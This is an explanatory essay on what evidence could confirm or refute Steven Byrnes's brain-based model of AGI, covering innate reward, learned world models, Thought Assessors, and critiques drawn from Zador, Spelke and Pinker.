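# What evidence could confirm or refute the brain-based case for AGI with innate reward, a learned world model and values attached to learned concepts

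## The three inferences and what it means to test them

Brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a machine with the full range of human intellectual ability that works by the same main principles of learning and motivation as the human brain. Nobody has built one. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety as a research fellow at Astera, argues that neuroscientists already know enough to predict its outline. He makes this case in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, a series of posts first published in 2022 and revised in January 2026. The machine would have a reward function that its programmers fix beforehand, a world model that it learns from experience, and values that become attached to concepts in that model.

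Each of these predictions rests on a claim about brains that is open to dispute. Byrnes admits that he finds it hard to tell how many neuroscientists agree with him, because most of them have never considered the question in his terms. Adam Marblestone, a scientist who argues for the same picture in the magazine Asterisk, calls it "far from validated in its details".

### Two subsystems

Most of the argument depends on five parts of the brain. The table gives each part's location and usual job, roughly as an introductory text would describe them, such as *Brain Basics*, a primer from the US National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke. The last column shows where each part falls in Byrnes's division of the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem.

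| Part | Where it lies | What it is commonly said to do | Byrnes's subsystem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex | The folded outer layer of the brain, as thick as two or three stacked dimes | Perception, voluntary movement, language, planning | Learning |
| Striatum | Deep inside the forebrain, the largest part of a group of cell clusters called the basal ganglia | Starting and choosing actions, learning from reward | Learning |
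| Cerebellum | A wrinkled ball at the back, under the main mass of the brain | Coordinating movement, practised skills | Learning |
| Hypothalamus | A pearl-sized structure near the base of the forebrain | Hunger, waking, hormones, emotion | Steering |
| Brainstem | The stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord | Breathing, heart rate, reflexes, some eye movements | Steering |

In Byrnes's account, the learning subsystem consists of the parts of the brain that begin life without useful content and acquire it. The steering subsystem contains circuits that evolution shaped and the genome specifies. In the second post of the series, *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes estimates that the learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of human brain volume, including about 80% for the cortex and striatum together and about 10% for the cerebellum.

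Byrnes uses the anatomical terms broadly. He includes in the cortex the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and part of the amygdala, which popular accounts link with fear. He groups the rest of the amygdala with his extended striatum. This puts the amygdala and the hypothalamus in different subsystems, although many older schemes group them together as an "emotional brain". It is also one reason his division differs from the discredited "triune brain" model, in which evolution added a mammal's brain on top of a lizard's. In *Two subsystems*, the third post, he holds that the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had simple versions of both subsystems.

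The line between the two subsystems also doesn't separate seeing from acting, or thought from feeling. Both subsystems process vision, the learning subsystem in the visual cortex and the steering subsystem in a brainstem structure called the superior colliculus. A mouse flees from a dark shape expanding overhead, which is often a diving bird. Byrnes attributes this to a brainstem detector wired directly to a brainstem escape circuit. The visual cortex may also come to hold a pattern for expanding dark shapes, but which neurons hold it depends on what the animal has learned, so the genome cannot specify a connection to them in advance.

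In July 2024 Byrnes removed the thalamus (a relay station in the middle of the brain) and the pallidum (a neighbour of the striatum) from the learning subsystem, which lowered its share from 96% to the present "more than 90%", but he kept all three inferences. He also expects minor exceptions, such as a small nucleus in the cortex or striatum that produces a useful behaviour without learning it.

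### Three claims that could be false

The claim about innate reward is that circuits specified by the genome, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, compute the reward signal from which the rest of the brain learns what to pursue. Pain lowers this signal, and eating when hungry raises it. Byrnes makes a strong version of this claim in his announcement of the revised series, where he writes that all human desires, including the desire for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from the innate reward function. His version would be false if some of the brain's basic training signal arose in learned circuitry with no innate source, or if people could acquire new ultimate aims by reasoning alone.

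According to the learned world model claim, all of an animal's stored patterns and predictions, from the look of an edge to the meaning of a mortgage, come from its own data. Byrnes lists among his opponents the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that evolution has equipped the mind with specialised modules. He also includes anyone who speaks of "evolutionary pretraining", the idea that the cortex resembles a neural network that evolution has already partly trained. If these opponents are right, parts of the cortex should do something useful before they have learned anything.

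The remaining inference, that values attach to learned concepts, connects innate reward to the learned world model. People want to get out of debt, but they have no innate detector for debt. Byrnes therefore proposes that the brain learns estimates of how good or bad things are and ties them to concepts in the world model, using learned circuits he calls Thought Assessors. Each one takes the currently active concepts as input and learns to predict one upcoming steering signal, such as whether the animal is about to salivate, cry or flee. There may be hundreds or thousands of them, probably in the extended striatum, and one predicts how good or bad the present thought is overall. The inference would fail if value signals followed only fixed sensory cues, or if the genome installed certain concepts in the cortex together with their values.

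One of these claims could be true while another is false. An animal might have innate reward and a cortex whose content is partly innate. Another might learn a rich model of its surroundings but attach value only to tastes and smells. The claims about the world model and the values are the most closely linked. If the genome does not determine which neurons will represent "cake", it cannot wire a value to those neurons, so the connection must be learned.

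### What learning from scratch allows

Much depends on how Byrnes defines learning from scratch. In his definition, part of a brain learns from scratch if its outputs at first help the organism no more often than chance, and become useful only through learning within the organism's lifetime. He compares it to a neural network that starts with random weights, and to a blank flash drive. The definition is stricter than the word "learning" suggests in one respect and much looser in several others.

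The claim does not describe a blank slate, because the genome still supplies the rules by which connections change, the rules that turn stored information into output, the large-scale wiring, and settings such as the speed of learning, which can vary by area and age. Byrnes says that even 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms in 50,000 patches of cortex would still be consistent with the claim, though he thinks the cortex is far more uniform than that. So finding that two cortical areas differ in their layers or connections would not count against the claim.

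It also doesn't favour nurture over nature, because the steering subsystem is full of instincts. A learning algorithm can itself produce behaviour that everyone would call innate, as Byrnes illustrates with an invented bird. Its brainstem has an inborn standard for good song but no instructions for producing it. The young bird tries out sounds, the brainstem evaluates them, and the learning subsystem gradually improves until the bird sings the same song as every other member of its species, all of whom learned it this way.

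Plasticity, the capacity of neural connections to change durably, is a broader notion still. Byrnes points to a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that strengthens as the mouse wins fights, making the animal more aggressive. This circuit is plastic, but it works like a counter with a single adjustable number. A learning algorithm in his sense usually has a great many adjustable numbers and would probably work better with more, whereas it is hard to say what enlarging a counter would mean. He grants that a mechanism could in principle fall between the two, but says the real cases he has met are clearly one or the other. So a changeable synapse in the hypothalamus does not show that the hypothalamus learns from scratch.

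The allowance that matters most for experiments is that learning can begin in the womb. Byrnes says so in a footnote, though he often writes as if the cortex were useless in a newborn. A fetus hears sounds, senses its own organs and feels the results of its own movements. Waves of spontaneous activity cross its retinas and may serve as practice data for the visual system. In its first three months after birth, an infant has another 4 million waking seconds to learn from.

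The claim can still be refuted, but only by useful content in the cortex, striatum or cerebellum that was not learned, either before or after birth. This is a much narrower category than "innate structure in the cortex". A critic may fairly complain that such content is hard to demonstrate, since the experimenter has to rule out fetal learning as well as ordinary experience.

### Reward, value and a slice of cake

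A little mathematics makes the difference between reward and value exact. Write the innate reward at a given moment as

r = R(b, s)

where b is the state of the body and s is the output of the innate sensory detectors. The function R belongs to the steering subsystem, and learning does not rewrite it.

In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014), Keramati and Gutkin offer one candidate for R. They define primary reward as an outcome's estimated ability to restore the body's internal balance. A later application of this idea to salt appetite, *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023), defines reward as the drop in a "drive" that grows with distance from a set point. In the simplest version, the drive equals that distance. An animal that is four units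 short of salt and takes in three units then earns a reward of 4 − 1 = 3. If it were already at its set point, the same three units would earn −3.

Now let z be the learned state, meaning whatever concepts are active in the world model, and let V(z) be the learned estimate of how much reward lies ahead from there. When the animal passes from z to a next state z′, it can compare what it expected with what it got:

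δ = r + γV(z′) − V(z)

This is the reward-prediction error. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant reward count for less than near reward. The estimate then shifts by a fraction α of the error, the learning rate:

V(z) ← V(z) + αδ

Both equations are standard, and the review *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* (2023) presents them in this form. The term γV(z′) allows learning without immediate reward. If prospects suddenly improve, and the improvement was predictable, the earlier state should have had a higher value.

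Suppose a child has never eaten cake. The value of the concept "eating cake" is 0, the reward for a taste is 1, and the learning rate is 0.5. For simplicity, nothing of interest follows the taste, so V(z′) is 0. At the first taste, the error is 1 and the value rises to 0.5. At the second, the error is 0.5 and the value rises to 0.75. At the third, the error is 0.25 and the value rises to 0.875. The error halves each time even though the tongue and brainstem supply the same reward.

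Suppose the child also knows that there is cake at grandmother's on Sundays. Nobody has ever rewarded the child for putting on shoes on a Sunday, but the world model predicts that the visit leads to cake. With a discount factor of 0.9 for the delay, the plan is worth 0.9 × 0.875, or about 0.79, before the child has ever carried it out. If the child thinks there is only an even chance of cake, the value drops to about 0.39. Because the system uses learned predictions to evaluate plans, it is an example of *model-based* reinforcement learning. An agent with no world model would have to make the trip, perhaps several times, before the value of cake spread back to putting on shoes.

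If the child then overeats at a party, one more bite yields a reward of 0. R drops immediately because the state of the body is one of its inputs. V is still 0.875 before that bite, which lowers it only to about 0.44. An experimenter can therefore separate R from V, which normally stay close together, by suddenly changing the state of the body.

The formula for R leaves out a detail that matters for testing. In the fuller theory, as Marblestone explains, the steering subsystem can also use the predictions of Thought Assessors when it computes reward. This is how an embarrassing mistake in front of a colleague could hurt even though no innate circuit represents colleagues. The rule for computing reward is still innate, but some of its inputs can be learned. A reward signal that responds to something learned therefore doesn't refute the theory by itself. To refute it, one would have to trace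 the signal back and find no innate rule at its source.

### When an observation counts as a test

Rival theories can share the equations for δ and V, which do not specify where the brain computes R or whether learning or evolution built the states z. Most neuroscientists already accept that brief bursts of activity in the midbrain's dopamine neurons carry something like δ; *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) calls this the canonical view. *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales* (2026) compared dopamine in monkeys with the errors from the simple rule in the cake example, with V starting at 0 in each session. Even if such a rule fits well, someone who believes in evolved cortical modules can accept the result as easily as Byrnes can.

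Newborn foals, which walk within about an hour of birth, raise the same difficulty. Someone who thinks evolution has pretrained the horse's cortex will cite this as evidence, but Byrnes also expects foals to walk early, because he credits the brainstem and other innate circuits. The walking alone cannot decide between these views, though an experiment that showed which circuits drive the legs might.

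Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, turns this into arithmetic. In its odds form, for a hypothesis H and a single rival K,

odds of H over K after the finding = odds before × (probability of the finding if H is true ÷ probability of the finding if K is true)

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which is 1 when both views predict a finding equally well. Such a finding should not change anyone's mind, however striking it is.

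As an illustration with invented numbers, someone might give the learned world model a probability of 0.8 and its rival 0.2, which is odds of 4 to 1. A finding that is three times more likely under the rival has a likelihood ratio of 1/3. It lowers the odds to 4 to 3 and the probability to 4/7, or about 0.57.

A person in that position has good reason to be less sure but still leans towards the original view. A second finding of equal strength would lower the probability to about 0.31, if the two were independent. Two papers that use the same recording method, or the same doubtful way of testing infants, may share an error and together provide little more evidence than one.

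The hard part in practice is estimating how probable a finding would be under each view before seeing it. Byrnes allows for minor exceptions, so one small, self-sufficient nucleus in the striatum would not be very surprising on his account and could not lower the odds that it is right by much. A large area of cortex that guided useful behaviour without any prior learning would be very surprising. A newborn's behaviour would be evidence that strong only if it was real rather than an artefact of the experiment, the infant had not learned it in the womb or since birth, and the cortex rather than the brainstem produced it. If any of these conditions is uncertain, the likelihood ratio moves closer to 1.

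## The case that the inferences are right

Supporters rely less on particular experiments than on an argument about what a genome can wire together. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes says that people rarely resist his view because of neuroscience data. More often, he says, they can't see how a brain whose cortex starts out useless could end up doing everything that brains do. Most of the supporters' case is an answer to that doubt.

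### Why the genome cannot point to a concept

Suppose an acquaintance called Rita says something about politics that implies she thinks you are stupid, and it stings. Byrnes uses this example in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, the thirteenth post of his series (revised in 2025). He thinks the wish to be liked is innate, partly because children crave admiration from a very young age. If so, a circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem has to react to Rita's remark, and Byrnes offers an argument about how it could.

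1. The cortex builds concepts by storing patterns in its input, and then patterns among those patterns. "Rita", "politics" and "she thinks I'm stupid" are all learned in this way.
2. Which neurons come to hold a pattern depends on the person's experience, and nothing labels them.
3. The genome can specify a connection only between places that it can pick out in advance, such as a type of cell in a certain region.
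4. It therefore cannot connect the neurons for Rita's insult to the innate circuit.
5. The insult does set off the circuit, so something must find the right neurons during the person's life.
6. A learning process can find them only if it receives a signal that marks its errors. That signal has to start in circuits that work without the learned concepts, or the same problem comes back.

Byrnes and Marblestone call this the symbol grounding problem, a term from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. The conclusion is that the brain needs a learned intermediary trained by an innate teaching signal.

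Alex Turner, who also works on AI safety, reached step 4 by reasoning from machine learning in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). Someone who wants an AI to value trees cannot write code before training to read off how many trees the AI believes there are, because nobody yet knows which of its circuits will represent trees. Turner argues that the genome likewise cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent "death", "my family" or "cheating on my partner". But it can build a detector for cute faces, because that detector can connect to cells in the retina, whose position is predictable.

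People born blind care about other people, even though their cortical functions are laid out very differently. Turner takes this as evidence against a genetically specified circuit that detects thoughts about people by checking a fixed place in the brain. Such a circuit would work only if everyone's concepts settled in roughly the same places, and in people born blind it would check the wrong place. Turner first put the chance that evolution had found some way to detect such thoughts below 4%, raised it to about 8% after a conversation with the researcher Richard Ngo, and later lowered it to 3%.

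The blindness argument works well against a circuit that depends on a fixed location, but less well against one that searches for neurons by how they respond. A commenter on Turner's post suggested that the genome could encode something like a few compressed pictures of trees, then connect whichever neuron responded to them most strongly. Turner thought such schemes unlikely to work, but Byrnes's solution also finds neurons by their responses. The addressing argument therefore excludes fixed wiring much more firmly than indirect access.

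Turner also notes that learning from scratch is sufficient for his conclusion but not necessary. Even if the cortex held some innate content, such as a preference for edges, the genome would not specify where the brain represents "debt".

### How a Thought Assessor would work

In Asterisk, Marblestone uses laughter to explain the intermediary. Many biologists think laughter evolved as a signal of play. Byrnes proposes that a circuit in the hypothalamus triggers it when there are mild signs of danger, such as batting or tickling, and no other reason for alarm. Tickling or peekaboo is enough to make a baby laugh. Adults laugh at puns and awkward silences, which no innate circuit could recognise.

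A Thought Assessor closes this gap by learning to predict the laugh from the concepts that are active in the cortex. Whether the hypothalamus then triggers a laugh provides the correct answer, and the connections change to reduce the error. In the simplest version of such a rule,

p = Σ wᵢzᵢ

wᵢ ← wᵢ + α(s − p)zᵢ

Here zᵢ is 1 if concept i is active and 0 if it isn't, wᵢ is the strength of its connection, and p is the prediction. The signal s is 1 if the innate circuit triggers a laugh and 0 if it doesn't, and α is again the learning rate, say 0.5.

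Suppose a father teases and tickles his child in the kitchen. The concepts "teasing" and "kitchen" are both active, the prediction is 0, and the child laughs, so both weights rise to 0.5. The next day the child is alone in the kitchen and doesn't laugh. The prediction was 0.5 too high, so the weight for "kitchen" falls to 0.25. Then the father tickles the child in the garden. "Teasing" alone gives a prediction of 0.5, the child laughs, and its weight rises to 0.75. When the father later teases the child over the phone, nothing touches the child's skin, but the assessor still outputs 0.75.

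That output solves the addressing problem because the genome can specify the connection from this predictor to the laughter circuit without having to locate "teasing". Byrnes adds that the steering subsystem sometimes acts on the prediction itself, in what he calls "defer-to-predictor mode", so the child may laugh on the phone with no innate trigger.

In a 2025 interview, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Marblestone about this kind of generalisation. An innate circuit may make people flinch at something small and dark skittering towards them, but Patel wanted to know why they also flinch when told that there is a spider on their back. Marblestone answered that the predictor has different inputs from the innate circuit. The concept "spider" is active in both situations, so what the predictor learned in one carries over to the other.

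Shame is harder to explain than laughter, which has an obvious trigger in tickling. Marblestone told Patel how embarrassed he would be if the AI researcher Yann LeCun heard him garble LeCun's theory on the podcast. On Byrnes's account, the steering subsystem has some crude innate cues of status and friendliness, and the cortical neurons that help to predict those cues can then trigger shame. But nobody has identified the cues. Byrnes is also less sure of the details in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), where he calls the innate detectors and the predictors "rock-solid" in his mind, but the specific circuits for compassion and admiration speculative.

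The scheme also needs extra mechanisms. If a spider appears while someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift, a simple predictor would learn to associate the fright with Taylor Swift. Byrnes therefore proposes that the brainstem forces attention onto the spider, and that the predictors learn little or nothing from imagined scenes. These additions are reasonable engineering, but each gives the theory another way to fit the facts.

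The scheme predicts particular mistakes, which is an advantage. Newly hatched geese follow whatever suitable object they see 13 to 16 hours after hatching, which is normally their mother but can be a boot or a box. In Byrnes's sketch, a simple visual detector in the midbrain trains a "mother" assessor during those hours, and then the training stops for good. Such a crude detector and such brief training would produce this error, though Byrnes says he hasn't read the imprinting literature deeply.

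### Two processors for each sense

By the same argument, any innate reaction to a sight needs a detector outside the visual cortex, and Byrnes thinks this is why the brain also has a superior colliculus. In *Two subsystems* he extends the argument to taste and smell. The gustatory cortex and a brainstem nucleus both process taste. Fruit flies send odour signals to the mushroom body, a learning centre, and also to a region called the lateral horn.

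The neuroscientist David Linden, in *The Accidental Mind*, treats the brain's two sensory systems as clumsy duplication left over from evolution. Byrnes replies that he would deliberately give an AGI both, because one can learn the smell of an individual tree while the other can react to danger without having to learn.

The duplication alone does little to decide between them, because evolution could have added a new visual system and kept the old one. Byrnes's account predicts more specifically that inborn reactions start from the colliculus and its equivalents, and never from a feature detector in the cortex that works before any learning.

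### One algorithm for many jobs

Cortical uniformity is the hypothesis that every part of the cortex runs more or less the same algorithm. Adult cortex handles vision, language, planning and movement, and Byrnes argues that learning is the only plausible explanation for how a common algorithm could do all of these. Engineers have trained one type of neural network, the transformer, to produce text, images, music or robot movements, depending on the data.

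He also points out that the cortex changes gradually from areas with three layers to areas with six. A learning algorithm has useful intermediate forms, because engineers can shrink or enlarge parts of a network and it will still learn, whereas there are none between two unrelated algorithms, such as one for sorting lists and one for solving logic puzzles.

Critics can dispute how uniform the cortex is. Uniformity also does not by itself imply learning from scratch, because a network can have the same design throughout and still start with trained weights, as believers in evolutionary pretraining suppose. To exclude this, Byrnes appeals to apparently random fine wiring that evolution could not have set in advance.

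Randall O'Reilly, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Davis, and Astera, supports the part of the case that concerns learning. In *This is how the Neocortex Learns* (2026), he writes that human cognitive functions emerge over years of learning from experience. He argues that the cortex approximates backpropagation, the method engineers use to train modern neural networks, in which errors at the output determine how each connection should change. In his model, the cortex predicts what will happen next, the outcome arrives within about a fifth of a second, and synapses change according to the difference between the activity during the prediction and the activity during the outcome.

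If O'Reilly is right, the cortex has a learning rule powerful enough to build a rich world model, as Byrnes's account requires. But the same rule would also improve a cortex that evolution had partly trained, so its existence wouldn't establish whether the cortex starts untrained. The paper doesn't argue for innate reward either. Byrnes reports that O'Reilly endorsed the idea of a cortex that learns from scratch when interviewed, but they disagree about the mechanism. Byrnes suspects that passing errors back through several layers of real neurons is complicated at best and perhaps impossible.

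### Why prediction supplies no goals

A system that only learns to predict its inputs ends up with a description of the world. That description may include the fact that a child is crying, but Byrnes argues that nothing in it makes the system want to help. He cites Hume's law, which holds that statements about what is the case cannot by themselves imply a statement about what ought to be. If someone says you should put pebbles in your ears and you keep asking why, the answers must eventually reach something you already care about.

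Jeff Hawkins, an engineer who also divides the brain into two parts, agrees that the cortex's model has no goals of its own. But he describes "we", meaning the model in the cortex, as hoping for a better future while the old brain resists. Byrnes accuses him of forgetting his own point, since a model without goals couldn't hope for anything.

In his announcement of the revised series, Byrnes adds that an artificial agent whose reward is always zero never develops a cause to fight for, and that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that drive parenting as well as aggression. Differences between species also fit this view. If people and squirrels have broadly similar learning algorithms, different rewards could explain why only squirrels learn to bury nuts.

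The argument gives good reason to think that motivation needs some source besides prediction, but it doesn't show that this source is in the hypothalamus and brainstem, or that learning never rewrites it. Those claims need anatomical evidence. Marblestone's version also includes more than a single reward function. He has argued since 2016 that evolution built many specialised training signals for different parts of the cortex, and some of these may shape what an animal perceives more than what it wants.

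### What explanatory success is worth

Byrnes's confidence comes mainly from his experience of working with the hypothesis, rather than from these arguments. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he writes that for years he has assumed that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum learn from scratch, and then tried to explain facts from neuroscience and psychology. The assumption rules out a great many explanations, so if it were wrong, he would expect to reach a dead end quickly. Instead, he keeps finding explanations that he considers elegant.

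This can count as evidence, but how much depends on how often he would have succeeded if the assumption were false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he would find a satisfying explanation for 95% of facts if the assumption were true and 85% if it were false. Each success then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.12, and ten independent successes multiply the odds that the assumption is true by only about 3. If the 85% were 50% instead, ten successes would multiply the odds by about 600.

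The true figure may well be nearer the weak case, for two reasons. The theory allows hundreds or thousands of Thought Assessors, innate cues that nobody has found, adjustable attention and learning before birth, and a resourceful theorist could use these to fit many facts. The successes also aren't independent, because the same person judged them all and used the same tools.

Some of the explanations also rely partly on the theory for support. Byrnes suggests that watching someone take a punch faintly activates the viewer's own cringe predictor, and that social instincts use this faint activation. One of his reasons is that he can't think of another way to build most social instincts if the rest of his model is right. That may be a sensible way to choose a hypothesis, but the hypothesis's success cannot then count as evidence for the model.

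Byrnes accepts that the method could produce evidence against his hypothesis. If nobody can say how a learning cortex would come to perform some function, he counts that as a sign that the hypothesis is wrong. He also grants that the right response to the symbol grounding problem might be to reject learning from scratch. But he was stumped by social instincts from 2019 until he had a sketch of an answer in 2024, and he kept the assumption throughout. A fairer test would be a prediction that he wrote down before anyone had the result, and that a believer in innate cortical modules would expect to fail.

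### What supporters should expect to see

Marblestone conceded to Patel that it is hard to name the exact next experiment. Byrnes proposes a concrete search in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. He expects the steering subsystem to contain a signal that means "I am thinking of another member of my species". To find it, he would locate an innate face detector in the brainstem, trace where its outputs go, and test those targets one by one.

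The supporters' arguments imply other expectations as well, and each comes with a result that would embarrass them.

| Evidence | What supporters should expect | What would embarrass them |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Inborn reactions run from sensory circuits in the brainstem and hypothalamus. Many separate teaching signals run from there to the striatum and amygdala. | The genome connects cortical neurons with a specific meaning to a specific innate reaction, and the connection works before any learning. |
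| Lesions | An animal that loses its cortex early keeps its inborn reactions and basic drives. Damage to small groups of hypothalamic cells removes particular drives. | An inborn reaction that owes nothing to learning depends on the cortex to select and guide it. |
| Newborns | The brainstem and hypothalamus run any useful behaviour that the infant has not learned, and crude imitations of the right cue can trigger it. | A large area of cortex guides useful behaviour that the infant could not have learned, even in the womb. |
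| Recordings | Cells in the striatum and amygdala come to predict particular innate reactions, and respond to learned signs of them, such as a word. Changing the innate signal retrains the cells. | Value signals follow only fixed sensory cues, or attach to a new concept with no innate teaching signal anywhere in its history. |
| Artificial agents | Agents with a fixed reward and a learned model come to pursue things that only the model represents. Without reward, they pursue nothing in particular. | Stable goals arise from prediction alone, in an agent that has no reward and no goal-directed behaviour to copy. |

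## The case that they are wrong or badly posed

Byrnes's argument that the genome cannot locate a learned concept assumes that the cortex learns its concepts. Some critics reject this assumption, holding that evolution has already put useful content in the cortex. Others think that wiring and learning overlap so much in a growing brain that nobody can say what the brain starts with. Still others doubt that the brain has a separate, fixed source of reward.

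### The head-start argument

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, imagines two otherwise equal species. Members of species X perform at 98% of their adult level at birth, while members of species Y start at 50% and need a month of learning to reach their adult level. X would outcompete Y because more of its young survive the first month and its generations are shorter.

Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, later helped to put this into a formula. In the model of Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, the chance p that an animal is still alive changes at each time step according to

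p(t+1) = p(t)[1 − α(1 − c(t))]

Here c(t) is the share of tasks that the animal gets right at time t, and α sets how much its mistakes endanger it. As an invented example, suppose each step is a day, α is 0.1 and adults get everything right. A young X then has a 0.998 chance of surviving each day, and about 94% survive for 30 days. If the young of Y average 75% over the month, their daily chance of survival is 0.975 and only about 47% survive. If X and Y started with equal numbers and had litters of equal size, X would outnumber Y by about a thousand to one after ten generations.

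Zador accepts that learning can be better than innate behavior when it leads to a higher level of adult performance. Evolution could give a fruit-eating animal a tendency to look for trees, but each animal has to learn where its local groves are. Shuvaev and colleagues also admit that their model does not explain why young mammals stay helpless for so long.

Zador gives striking examples of innate behavior. Spiders can hunt as soon as they hatch. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and a mouse reared by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents. But these examples, like the formula and the newborn foals, concern whole animals, so they don't show which part of the brain is responsible. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes complains that Zador never considers whether the cortex might differ from the brainstem in this respect.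 If the brainstem already brings an animal close to its adult level, an innate cortex also has much less to add.

A neuroscientist who commented under Byrnes's post applied the argument to the cortex itself, asking why evolution wouldn't give the visual cortex a rough idea of an edge from the start, since there have been edges to see for as long as there have been eyes. The obvious evidence for this would be neurons tuned to edges in animals that have never seen anything.

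Byrnes answered by pointing to a feature of brain wiring called pattern separation. In the cerebellum and in the input layer of many cortical areas, many tiny cells mix incoming signals in various combinations. Byrnes thinks it is random which nearby signals each cell receives. If so, a neuron further along cannot use its inputs until it has learned what they represent, and evolution cannot set its connections in advance.

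The commenter objected that some areas, such as the motor cortex, lack this input layer, and Byrnes himself attributes it to many areas, not all. The commenter also said that the connections leading out of the layer are not random, but allowed that learning might have produced their order. Another objection cited edge-tuned neurons in animals whose eyelids had been kept shut. Finally, the commenter noted that the sensory areas contain orderly maps in which neighbouring cells respond to similar things. Mixing signals at random among similar neighbours still gives a fairly predictable result, which evolution could exploit. Byrnes's reply therefore seems stronger for the cerebellum than for the sensory cortex, where it depends on how different the mixed signals are.

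### The genomic bottleneck

Both sides appeal to the small size of the genome. A roundworm has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, few enough for its genome to list. Zador shows why the human genome cannot do the same. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, so naming the target of one connection takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits. With some 10¹⁴ connections, the full list would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters at two bits each, so the list would be about 600,000 times too large to fit.

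Byrnes expects randomness in the wiring because he finds it hard to imagine that a genome of less than a gigabyte dictates the exact connections of 50 billion cells in the cerebellum. Zador concludes instead that the genome contains compact rules for wiring, and calls the limit that forces this compression the genomic bottleneck. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size. Such a grid would do nothing interesting, so the dispute is over whether a short rule can specify a network that performs a difficult task before it learns.

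Shuvaev and colleagues tested this with artificial networks. They gave each neuron a binary label, loosely modelled on the molecules on the surface of real neurons. A small "genomic" network took the labels of two neurons and output the strength of their connection. The researchers briefly trained a large network to read handwritten digits, adjusted the small network to reproduce its connections, and rebuilt the large network from the small one's output. They repeated this cycle 500 times.

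The large network had 636,010 adjustable numbers and its "genome" had 1,973. After being rebuilt, and before any further training, the large network recognised 94% of new digits. Guessing would get 10%, and an ordinary network gets about 98% after full training. With a "genome" of only 613 numbers, the score was still 79%. When the researchers shuffled the rule's connections, the score fell to chance, so the success depended on which neurons the rule connected. In another test, a simulated cheetah ran forward properly on its first attempt.

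This removes one reason to believe in learning from scratch, because a small genome can in principle produce useful starting connections. It also weakens the addressing argument. The output neuron for "7" has the same label in every copy of the network, so a genome that installs a detector for "7" could also connect it to an innate reaction. If evolution had installed any concepts in the cortex, it could have attached values to them without a Thought Assessor.

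The experiment doesn't show that evolution has done this. Each cycle copied what the large network had learned back into its "genome", which natural selection cannot do directly, although Shuvaev and colleagues argue that the net effect is similar. The digits also stayed the same throughout. A network started from the digit "genome" learned to sort pictures of clothing slightly more slowly than one started with random connections. Evolution could use such rules for things that stay the same for millions of years, such as edges and perhaps faces, but hardly for something as recent as mortgages.

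### Concepts that may come before experience

Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, thinks evolution gives infants knowledge of much more than edges. Her *Précis of What Babies Know* (2024) proposes six systems of "core knowledge", for objects, places, number, agents, social beings, and the forms and uses of particular kinds of things, such as plants. They work automatically and unconsciously from early infancy, and people keep them for life.

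The knowledge in these systems is abstract and quite limited. Newborns who hear a sequence of syllables look longer at a display with the same number of objects, but only if the number in the other display differs by a ratio of about three to one. They can tell 4 from 12 but not 4 from 8. In another experiment, a toy duck and a shoe appeared one at a time from behind a screen. Infants usually look longer at something unexpected, but when the screen was removed, ten-month-olds looked no longer at one object than at two. They track objects by their paths through space and don't yet use the difference between a duck and a shoe to count them.

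Core knowledge is a more direct problem for Byrnes's account of values than innate edges would be. If the genome installs the concept of a social partner at a predictable place in the cortex, it might also connect the wish to be liked directly to that concept. But innate concepts don't necessarily come with innate values. Spelke (2024), in *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know*, doubts that infants have an innate moral core, because their judgements of helpful and unhelpful characters develop gradually.

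Some of Spelke's evidence also suggests a source outside the cortex. Newborns see a partly hidden moving rod as one complete object only when it moves in rapid jumps, which Spelke describes as a signature of processing in the superior colliculus. Byrnes would expect an inborn ability to come from there. Newly hatched chicks can also keep track of hidden objects, and it is likewise an open question which part of the brain gives them that ability.

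Knowledge of places is better evidence against Byrnes because it depends on the hippocampus, which he uses as an example of a system that is useless until it has stored something. Spelke cites research suggesting that animals represent possible courses of action in the hippocampus before they have taken any action. According to Zador, the readiness to form a map is innate, and experience fills in each particular map. Byrnes could accept that, unless the map usefully guides the animal before experience fills it in.

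The two sides also use different definitions. For Spelke, a cognitive system is innate if it is present and working at the infant's first informative encounter with the things it applies to. A fetal brain might train itself on activity it generates internally, so that it is ready for objects before it meets any. Spelke suspects that such activity provides the fetal brain's most important experiences. Spelke would call the resulting system innate, while Byrnes would call it learned from scratch. Rearing an animal in darkness could not decide between them in that case, because an experimenter would also have to block or alter the internal activity.

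Steven Pinker draws on similar findings to defend his view that the mind has evolved modules. In an essay published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, he points to infants' early grasp of objects, intentions, numbers, faces, tools and language, and to the molecules that help structure the brain as it grows. The molecular evidence does little to distinguish his view from that of Byrnes, who agrees that the genome lays out the large-scale wiring. According to Metapsychology's review of *The Blank Slate*, Pinker also denies that the success of generic neural networks shows that the mind has little innate structure.

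Zador's comparison between machine and child learning supports this side. Researchers trained one system that answers questions about images on more than 10 million labelled examples. A child who asked one question every second would need almost four months without sleep to hear as many answers. But Zador concedes that the child also receives a vast stream of unlabelled sights and sounds, and that no known theorem rules out an algorithm that learns quickly from it.

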